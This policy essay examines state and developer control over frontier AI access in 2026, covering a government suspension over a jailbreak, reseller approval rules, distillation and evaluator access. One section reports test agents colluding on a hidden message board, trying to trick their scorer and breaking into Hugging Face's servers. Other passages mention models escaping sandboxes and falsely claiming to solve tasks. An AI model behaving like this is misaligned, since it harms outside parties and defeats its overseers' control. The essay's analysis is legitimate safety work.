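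Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it may reduce users' privacy for longer, because Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship.

### What evidence the government gave

The directive did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Officials told the company verbally about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it.

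The source turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

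Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak had reached only its "safety margin". Fable's classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore get only harmless material. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

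Many security experts agreed. SC Media reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter that called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories regarded checking code for flaws as defensive work and noted that people could do it with GPT-5.5, older Claude models or Kimi. According to The National, at least 100 executives, security experts and academics raised such concerns with the government.

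If they were right, the order prevented very little harm by the marginal-risk test, because a criminal who lost access to Fable could have found the same flaws with Kimi.

However, Anthropic's tests of weaker models can't establish by themselves its claim that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Fable's underlying model. The tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had found, and the flaws in that demonstration were minor and already known. Weak and strong models can both find such flaws, just as a beginner and a grandmaster can both solve an easy chess problem. Officials could reasonably have worried that the same request, applied to harder code, would bring out abilities that only Fable's underlying model had.

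### How the order ended

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was vaguer, writing that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune,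 2026). Other developers could not tell from that word what their own models must do to stay on sale.

A milder measure was probably available. Fable already passed blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Until the new classifier was ready, Anthropic could have sent Opus 4.8 every request to check code for flaws and kept Fable running for other uses, such as writing letters or studying chemistry. There is no public sign that the government asked for this first.

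### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

OpenAI avoided a similar shutdown by agreeing to a slower release. On 26 June it opened its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. Roytburg and Nolan reported that the government had cleared the customers, which would be a much greater power than being told who they were. Everyone else had to wait until 9 July, according to the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*.

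The preview covered three models. OpenAI judged that even the strongest, Sol, did not reach its "Critical" danger level for cybersecurity. The company said the cheaper Terra was competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on the market, so delaying Terra probably prevented little misuse.

A 13-day delay does most users little harm, and OpenAI used the preview to check whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. But the company said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, builders and defenders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the government "picking the customers". OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest, and it picks the customers for its own strongest cyber models. Still, a government rejection may shut a customer out of both OpenAI and Anthropic, while a customer that only OpenAI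 rejects can try Anthropic.

In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that this had already happened (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). They said that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had previously drawn up its own list of partners for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had done the same for Daybreak, but both lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

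Both accounts could be true in a sense. No law required the companies to submit their lists, but they had just watched the Commerce Department take a model off the market in one evening and may not have felt free to refuse. The access rules Anthropic published in October mention a joint review with the government only for the highest tier, so the government's role may have narrowed since.

### The review framework in December 2026

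The White House finished its framework around the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Officials arranged to discuss it with industry on 4 August, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports.

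The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it released. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has read the criteria can design its next model to meet them, while a small company that hasn't seen them has to guess.

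Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the records and sued for them. The government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The White House does not seem to have published the full text since.

Tam reports in *United States*, a summary for businesses, that by late November the framework was still voluntary and Congress had passed none of the bills that would make such reviews compulsory. The White House had meanwhile added its Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six large companies. It is 308 words long and has few details. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

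CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that the administration and the companies agreed to on 3 December. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring its models by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. These steps concern how companies monitor their own models, and a customer would not learn from them why the government had kept it off a list.

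### The case for state control

Officials may know of security threats that developers don't. The NSA might know that a foreign army has already broken into the computers of several power companies and needs only a better tool to do damage. The agency may be unable to warn a developer without revealing how it found out. A company deciding alone could then release its model just when that army is ready to use it.

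That argument is sound in general, but little in the Fable case supports it. The warning came from Amazon's researchers, and nothing made public suggests that secret intelligence was involved.

A better argument is about authority. Anthropic alone decided who would get Mythos Preview, and the organisations it left out had nobody else to appeal to. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and it had spent months describing its models as dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, as saying that if a company keeps doing this, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

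Girnus explains why the government might have acted, but a product's danger doesn't justify every restriction on it. The argument from democracy works only if voters can find out what officials decided and why.

### The case against it

The most serious objection to the order is that Anthropic had no published standard to meet and almost no time to contest it. The government issued the order even though Anthropic had given it access to Fable before the launch and US officials had helped test the model's safeguards for weeks. Anthropic could have gone to court but chose to negotiate, which was probably faster. A customer such as Legion could not negotiate, because the government was dealing with Anthropic.

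Secret standards also make it hard to rule out favouritism. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Kahn reports that some observers saw the June directive as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The later request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But that was a request made before launch, while Anthropic received a binding order after launch. Officials owed the public an explanation for the difference in treatment, since GPT-5.5 could reproduce the Amazon findings and stayed on sale.

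The order also harmed US allies. Ball found it absurd that the administration favoured selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models. On its face, the directive also applied to staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards, so it may have reduced outside scrutiny of the model. Asked whether the AI measures contradicted US efforts to build a coalition of allies, the State Department told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance in technology. That reply doesn't explain what the US gained by cutting off a hospital in Manchester.

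The free-speech group FIRE objected for a different reason. Its legislative counsel, John Coleman, warned of a future in which a few people control a powerful "expressive technology" without democratic transparency and accountability. People use chatbots to write speeches, articles and complaints about their governments, so officials who choose who may use them also influence who can express themselves well. The directive didn't target anyone's opinions, and other chatbots remained available. The danger would be greater if officials routinely approved lists of users, because they could leave out a newspaper that criticized them without having to explain why.

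### Was this human oversight?

The government gained some control over the model. It could have Fable stopped within hours, and it got a fault corrected. It also won promises of earlier access, which should help officials see more next time, though Anthropic says some of these promises reflect work it was already doing.

When officials issued the order, they had only a report about one technique and no agreed way to judge how serious it was. The licence requirement also couldn't fix the fault, which required retraining a classifier. Anthropic did that, and could have done so while the model was running. The order left the public without Fable for 19 days. Stopping access makes sense when there may be a danger, but someone should then quickly check whether the danger is real.

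Oversight by officials also depends on having enough of them with the right skills. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story from November, says that CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Outsiders can therefore no longer read them to check whether officials are restricting the right models. Two former officials said that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that politicians would alter or bury its findings, while others thought that the change might bring it more money and influence.

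### A published rule with an appeal

By comparison, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to block the model.

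Under that rule, the department would have had to show a judge how a request to fix flaws in code could lead to such a disaster. It would probably have failed on the public evidence. But the bill's high threshold suits the company that wrote it. A judge might also take weeks to decide while criminals used a real universal jailbreak.

A compromise would let the department suspend a model at once but give it only five days to persuade a judge. With the same evidence, Fable might have been available again on 17 June, two weeks sooner. Customers such as Legion could have told the judge how the suspension was harming them, and officials could have shown the judge classified material in private.

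The judge would still need a standard for jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique seems to add little ability, but it may be easy to find, since it amounted to asking for help with code. A published rule would have to state how much each factor counts. The European Commission's grounds for restricting a model are also fairly broad, but developers can read them beforehand.

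## Approval of resellers and limits on rivals

Developers write their own access rules and can publish them in advance. On 21 October 2026, OpenAI announced that anyone running a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that lets third parties directly reach its models, would need its review and approval. The rule took effect on 20 November. Under OpenAI's usage policies, a company doesn't need approval just because it uses a model to power its own application.

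EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives model routers and AI gateways as examples of intermediaries. A router sells access to many developers' models through one account. A gateway passes on a company's requests and adds features such as spending limits and logs. Some services do both.

The maths tutor is therefore exempt. Its owner would need approval to start selling schools a key that let them send the model any prompt. The policy doesn't make clear whether a chat app that lets people pick a model and ask it anything would need approval. Its users can use the model almost as freely as a router's customers can, but the model also powers the app's main feature.

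### How a gateway can hide the user

Suppose the tutor company buys its access from the router OpenRouter instead of opening an account with OpenAI. Cloudflare, which runs a gateway, publishes a sample request to an OpenAI model that travels through both services. The request contains the model's name, the question, and a token that identifies an OpenRouter customer. A pupil's question would take the same path:

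1. The pupil types the question. The tutor's server knows which pupil it is.
2. The server sends the question to the gateway with the company's OpenRouter token. Nothing in the request names the pupil.
3. OpenRouter checks the token, charges the tutor company and forwards the text to OpenAI under its own account.
4. OpenAI receives the text and sees OpenRouter's account. It sees neither the pupil nor the tutor company.

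If one pupil keeps asking dangerous questions, OpenAI can still refuse to answer them, but the only account it can close is the router's. If that account serves 10,000 companies with 100 users each, closing it would cut off a million people.

A safety identifier solves much of this problem if every business along the path passes it on. Vercel's gateway already lets customers attach one. However, OpenAI warns that a block works only if the application stops the blocked person from opening a new account. A dishonest router could also attach a new identifier to every request, so that OpenAI couldn't use the identifiers to link requests from the same person.

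Some gateways hide much less. The service described in Fastly's *Route, control, and monitor AI model traffic* (2026) lets a customer supply its own OpenAI key, which Fastly stores and uses on the customer's behalf. OpenAI then sees the customer's account, much as it would without the gateway. Requiring approval for such a gateway would add little control, but the policy's wording doesn't clearly exempt it.

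### What approved gateways must do

According to EconoTimes, approved providers must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address problems and align their enforcement. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese technology article, interprets the last duty to mean that a person blocked on one site is blocked on others too.

Such a ban requires different routers to recognise the same person. If two routers scramble the same email address by the same method, they get the same code, which they can compare without revealing the address. A banned person who used a second email address would still look like a new customer. Checking identity papers would catch more of these people, but every router would then hold sensitive records about customers who only wanted to try a model.

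Those records could leak. Between July and November, the security firm Dragos sent about two million test prompts through OpenRouter, each containing a unique link or a decoy credential. People then used some of the planted credentials, which showed that companies hosting models for OpenRouter had exposed customers' prompts. OpenRouter removed three hosts and said its own systems had not been breached. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that nobody had named the three, while ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* names Together AI, Phala and Novita. The leaks those three disclosed involved Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, which OpenAI's rule doesn't cover, but they still show that each extra company between a user and a model is another place where conversations can leak.

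### Which routers can comply

Early reaction to the rule was mostly commentary about who could meet it. Huxiu thought OpenRouter was best placed. OpenRouter charges the developers' own prices plus a 5.5% fee on deposits, and the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy it. EasyRouter, a Chinese service, says it buys access through official channels, so it could at least apply.

The choice is harder for b.ai, a router that Justin Sun, founder of the cryptocurrency network Tron, launched in May 2026 with anonymous payment. It had more than two million users by July. A router can't easily investigate customers it has promised not to identify. Huxiu concluded that b.ai would have to change its service greatly or give up OpenAI's models.

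Customers of a router that loses access to GPT can switch to Claude, Gemini or a Chinese model with almost no effort, since the router already sells those. Contrary Research's *OpenRouter* reports that the router of that name offers more than 500 models. Switching spares honest customers much of the harm of losing GPT, but someone misusing GPT may also switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

### Copying a model through its answers

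OpenAI also wants to know who is behind a router because a customer may be copying its model. In distillation, a company sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. The student learns more from worked solutions than from final answers alone, so developers hide much of the reasoning that their models write before answering.

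In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract this hidden reasoning. According to Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 accounts on 24 and 25 July, or about four per account. It later found a related group of over 15,000 users and had stopped their activity by 28 July. Four requests are too few to make any single account look unusual, so OpenAI could detect the pattern only by comparing accounts, which is harder if a router hides them.

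Anthropic's figure, also from September, was nearly 200 million suspect exchanges. The two counts don't show which company suffered more, because OpenAI's covers one technique over two days. A suspect exchange also isn't proof of copying, since a company testing its product with thousands of similar questions may look much like one collecting training data.

Both companies prohibit customers from using outputs to train substitute models. OpenAI's new policy also prohibits its customers from using a model to score, rank or correct a rival model's training examples, or from doing any of this for someone else. Customers may use outputs for research, software development and benchmarking within those limits.

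OpenAI argues on safety grounds that training on its outputs "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". A student model trained on thousands of good answers about code becomes better at code. It doesn't learn to refuse dangerous requests unless its training includes refusals, and OpenAI's monitoring covers only the company's own servers. If the student model's owner then publishes the weights, nobody can monitor the copies.

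This is a real danger, though it depends on what the second developer does. A careful developer could train its student model to refuse harmful requests, test the model, and monitor its users. OpenAI's ban also covers such developers, unless their contracts contain an exception.

### Would stopping distillation slow Chinese developers?

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled ChatGPT at a much lower reported cost, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. If he was right, cutting off distillation should delay later Chinese releases. But US controls on advanced chips also affect the same companies, so we can't tell from a late release alone which measure delayed it.

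The two effects also depend on each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory needs 100 units of computing to develop a model by itself, but only 60 if it can train the model on a stronger model's answers.

| | 20 units a month | 10 units a month, under chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| With distillation | 3 months | 6 months |
| Without distillation | 5 months | 10 months |

Stopping distillation adds two months on its own, and chip controls add three. Together they add seven, because a laboratory short of chips needs distillation more. Nobody could divide the seven months between the two measures, since two of those months appear only when both are in force.

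Researchers might learn more by comparing laboratories that have similar chips after only some of them lose access to American models. They could also check whether a Chinese model repeats an American model's unusual mistakes, although training on web pages full of AI-written text can cause this repetition without deliberate copying.

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) already prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. By July 2026, open models had come within four to seven months of closed ones on AISI's cyber tests. Contractual bans have therefore not kept rivals far behind, though the gap might have been wider with better enforcement or narrower with no ban.

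### Anthropic's rule about owners

Anthropic restricts customers by where they are and who controls them. An update in force since 12 November bars the use of Claude in regions Anthropic doesn't support, which include China. It also bars any organisation with its headquarters or legal home in such a region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic called the update a clarification of its existing policy.

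A textile company in Hamburg with a 60% Chinese owner therefore can't use Claude to write invoices. It could if the Chinese owner held 40% and didn't control the company. The restriction makes it harder for an AI laboratory to buy access through a foreign subsidiary, and it covers cases where a government might compel a parent company to hand over what it has learned. But it also shuts out the textile company, which probably doesn't pose such a risk. Like the nationality rule the US government imposed on Fable, it uses origin as a rough substitute for intent.

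The rule also works only as well as the checks at the point of sale. When b.ai launched, it advertised Claude and GPT under a single key. If a router accepts anonymous payment, its operator doesn't know who owns its customers.

### Four tests for a safety rule

A restriction can make a model safer and also earn its developer money. Huxiu reports that some unofficial resellers charge 5% to 30% of OpenAI's prices, often by using pools of stolen, leaked or discounted accounts. Closing them down would protect OpenAI's revenue whether or not it improved safety. Outsiders can examine a rule even when they can't know the company's motives for it.

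OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now monitors its frontier models across most internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools. OpenAI is therefore asking gateways to do roughly what it says it does itself, though outsiders can't measure how much "most" leaves out. The training ban applies only to customers, so OpenAI can still train new models on its own outputs. This is consistent with the safety argument as long as OpenAI adds safeguards to each new model.

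The approval rule fits the stated risk fairly well, because misuse is harder to investigate when the user is hidden. It is less suited to dealing with the worst resellers. According to Huxiu, the research paper *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid and 400 free resellers and found that nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal planted cloud credentials and one took cryptocurrency. Such sellers are unlikely to apply for approval, and those who resell stolen accounts were already breaking OpenAI's 2023 terms. A public register of approved gateways would at least help customers avoid them.

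The training ban fits its stated risk less well because it depends on whether the new model is meant to replace OpenAI's. Suppose the tutor company wanted to stop paying OpenAI, so it used GPT's answers to train a tiny model that could only mark fractions. The company would apparently break the rule, although the model couldn't hurt anyone. A far more dangerous model might fall outside this clause if nobody intended it as a substitute, though OpenAI's bans on weapons and hacking could still cover it.

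OpenAI accepts appeals from anyone who thinks it has enforced a policy wrongly. Huxiu reports that OpenAI will also reconsider a restriction if the customer's conduct or safeguards have changed enough to resolve the original concern. But the usage policies set no criteria or deadline for approving an intermediary. OpenAI decides both the application and the appeal, so a refused router can get an independent review only in court.

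OpenAI began identity checks for organisations using its API in 2025. A consultant quoted by IT Brew (2025) compared them to the "know your customer" rules that cryptocurrency businesses follow to prevent money laundering. As a narrower rule, OpenAI could extend such checks to every router, require safety identifiers, and audit a sample. A router that had 10,000 customers but sent five million different identifiers would soon attract attention.

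OpenAI could also restrict only the dangerous abilities. In its guidance on special cyber access, OpenAI tells organisations not to enable that access on accounts that serve customers or other third parties. A similar rule for routers would still let them sell ordinary models. Contracts can reduce some of the remaining risk. For example, Databricks' *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* makes customers who build chat applications limit the conversation to a particular topic.

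These measures would probably give OpenAI most of the control it gets from approving resellers, but less power over who may compete. Approval works better when a single answer could do great harm, because an audit may come too late. It also suits large routers, which can handle the paperwork. Huxiu expects the requirement to protect them from smaller competitors.

### Cursor and its new owner

In August 2026, after SpaceX had bought the company that makes the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models. The planned date was 12 November, which gave customers more than two months to prepare. SpaceX develops the Grok models, and Cursor competes with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

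Cursor's users would have sent the same code through the same product the day after the sale, so removing them does little to prevent misuse unless the new owner weakens Cursor's checks. The distillation argument is more relevant, because Cursor already had its own model and its new owner, SpaceX, has both the computing power and a reason to train a substitute. OpenAI can't check whether outputs from Cursor end up in Grok's training data.

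OpenAI could have restricted Cursor more narrowly by continuing to supply it on condition that it stored OpenAI's outputs separately and let an independent auditor check that nobody trained on them. OpenAI could have ended access if Cursor refused or broke the agreement. An audit might miss a small leak, but cutting off Cursor doesn't fully prevent training on the outputs either, because SpaceX could collect them through other accounts.

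A company may have an ordinary commercial reason for not supplying a rival, but if it presents that reason as oversight, customers and regulators might accept a restriction they would otherwise question. Programmers who wanted OpenAI's models could get them elsewhere, so they mainly lost convenience. Other companies that build on OpenAI's models have more reason to worry, because they could lose their supplier through a takeover even if they had followed every rule.

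### Must a developer share its model?

Competition law sometimes obliges a dominant company to deal with a rival that can't compete without something the company controls, such as a port or a network. Lawyers call such a resource an essential facility. Supporters of applying the idea to general-purpose models point out that very few companies can afford to train the best ones, while thousands build on them. A developer that also sells applications can watch which products succeed on its API, launch its own version and cut off the original product's access.

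Opponents reply that forced sharing discourages investment. If rivals paid only what it costs to run a model, the developer alone would bear the cost of training it. A court would also have to set the price and supervise the terms for years. These models also have substitutes, and a router's customers can switch between them easily, which is evidence against calling any one of them essential. However, a security firm may need the very best model, and it would be worse off if several developers refused it at once.

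American courts are reluctant to impose such duties. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court neither adopted nor rejected the essential-facilities doctrine, and it warned that forced sharing can weaken the incentive to invest. A builder in Cursor's position would do better to rely on *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had stopped selling a joint lift ticket with its smaller rival. The company had given up a profitable arrangement without a convincing business reason. Protecting a model from copying might well count as such a reason.

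European law leaves more room for a claim. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a rival generally had to show that it could not do without the facility it had been refused. The EU's Court of Justice relaxed that condition in 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that if a dominant company has built a platform for outsiders to use, refusing access can be unlawful even if the app could survive without it. An API is arguably such a platform. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security.

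That exception would require a developer to support its safety reason with evidence. OpenAI might be able to show that an anonymous router had repeatedly ignored warnings about a user planning cyberattacks. It would have a harder time showing that a coding tool became a security risk because its shares had been sold. But the claimant would first have to prove that OpenAI dominates a market, which is hard while Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies sell similar models.

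A duty to treat customers alike would be milder than a duty to supply everyone. The developer could set any safety conditions it liked, as long as it published them and applied them equally to rivals, partners and its own products. It could still cut off a router that hid misusers, but it could not cut one off just because its ownership had changed.

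## The Hugging Face incident and access for outside evaluators

OpenAI's rules for resellers and rivals, like most of the restrictions before them, apply to people outside the developer. But in July 2026, the harm came from OpenAI's own tests of how well several of its models could hack. During the tests, the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### How the attack came to light

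For the tests, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task without step-by-step human direction. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the non-profit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

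| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board during training |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | Agents in the new hacking tests set up another message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
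| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of suspicious activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and before joining the attack, some wrote in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorised. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

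Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. When it went public, it had already reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. For example, the leaders who handled the outage in early July apparently didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. OpenAI was technically able to stop these agents, but nobody in a position to do so understood what was happening.

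On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem: Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that the models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. METR was later investigating those breaches too.

### What limits on public access could not have stopped

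About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. No customer could use it, so vetting customers or approving their products would have made no difference. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents inside the company gained administrator access to one of its internal services on 26 June, the same day its first partners got access to Sol.

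Testing models just before release would also have failed because the behaviour arose much earlier in development, as Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses only internally. The voluntary US review has the same gap, because models that developers don't plan to release might never reach it.

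Limits on public access may still prevent other harms. OpenAI had switched off Sol's cybersecurity classifiers for the tests, and METR thinks the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. A criminal with an unfiltered copy could have deliberately sent hundreds of agents to attack a hospital. Filters and vetting can reduce that danger, but not the danger from a developer's own experiments.

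OpenAI switched the classifiers off to measure what the models could do without them. Safety then depended on isolating and monitoring the agents. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments and more computing power for monitoring agents' reasoning. It also stopped even its own researchers from using the research model. This restriction on access was probably justified, but it affected only a few employees and left public access unchanged.

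### What outsiders learned in six days

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, instead of the two days originally planned. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, such as which models took part and whether agents hid their actions, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. They received the messages and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the main model.

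The evaluators' understanding improved with more access. At first they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They thought the recurring word "PHASEONE" referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, OpenAI added a broader set of 1,196 records, and they learned that "PHASEONE" was usually the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

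Many of the records also ran to millions of tokens, too long to read in six days, so the researchers had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. METR couldn't rule out that the AI agents had lied.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR said that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report marked. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator that depends on companies for future invitations has a reason to go easy on them, even if nobody asks it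 to.

The agreement did not cover several important questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's investigation can neither confirm nor refute that allegation.

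### Which access answers which question

When a developer promises researchers "access", it could mean access to only a model's answers, or also to its reasoning, weights, earlier versions and training data. Researchers may be allowed to query the model but not to switch off its safeguards, retrain it or publish what they find. The developer may offer access to everyone, to registered academics, or to one group it has invited.

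Suppose a tester suspects that a coding model cheats when it can't solve a problem. She sends it 1,000 problems, 200 of which have no solution, and it claims to have solved 30 of those 200. Ordinary queries were enough to show that it falsely claimed to solve 15% of the impossible problems, but she will need more access to answer her next questions.

| What she wants to know | What she needs |
|---|---|
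| Did the model know that the problem was impossible? | Its raw reasoning, which developers mostly hide from customers |
| Did training reward this behaviour? | Training records and earlier versions of the model |
| Would different training cure it? | Permission to retrain the model with some data removed |
| Would the developer notice the model cheating on internal work? | Monitoring records and interviews with staff |

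The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked for much the same access when outsiders investigate an incident. OpenAI's own analysis found that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and for the code that graded them. Investigators would need training records to see that trend, because questioning the finished model would not reveal it.

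Querying a model is also a poor way to find rare behaviour. If it does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a tester who makes 1,000 runs has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. A developer with logs of ten million runs would have about 1,000 examples. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

But queries have a great advantage because the developer doesn't choose the questions. Moore and colleagues got dangerous replies from therapy bots just by writing to them, and other researchers can repeat that kind of test. Open-weight models let outsiders go beyond queries without permission, though the developer may still withhold the training records. So outside scrutiny needs ordinary access for many people as well as deep access for a few. A developer can offer both and still keep its models' most dangerous abilities from the public.

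### Testing without an invitation

In 2024, researchers who tested a model without an invitation risked losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that developers' policies generally prohibit inputs that draw out undesirable answers, and that a developer can respond to a breach by closing the account or going to court. A researcher can breach such a policy by asking a model for racist insults to test whether it will write them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) mentions a milder penalty, a limit on how many queries the user can send.

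Invited evaluators have gained considerable access since then. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. They kept the right to approve which non-public information METR disclosed.

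Uninvited researchers have gained much less. OpenAI's current usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", a phrase that was already in the policies in October 2025. The policies permit model evaluation, but they don't define the phrase or explain why such testing is forbidden.

It is therefore unclear what the ban covers. OpenAI advises companies that build on its models to attack their own products before launch. The owner of the maths tutor should apparently try to make it give dangerous advice, but a teacher who did the same to warn other schools might be breaking the rules. Psychologists who send ChatGPT invented messages from suicidal users might also be breaking them, unless OpenAI counts their study as evaluation.

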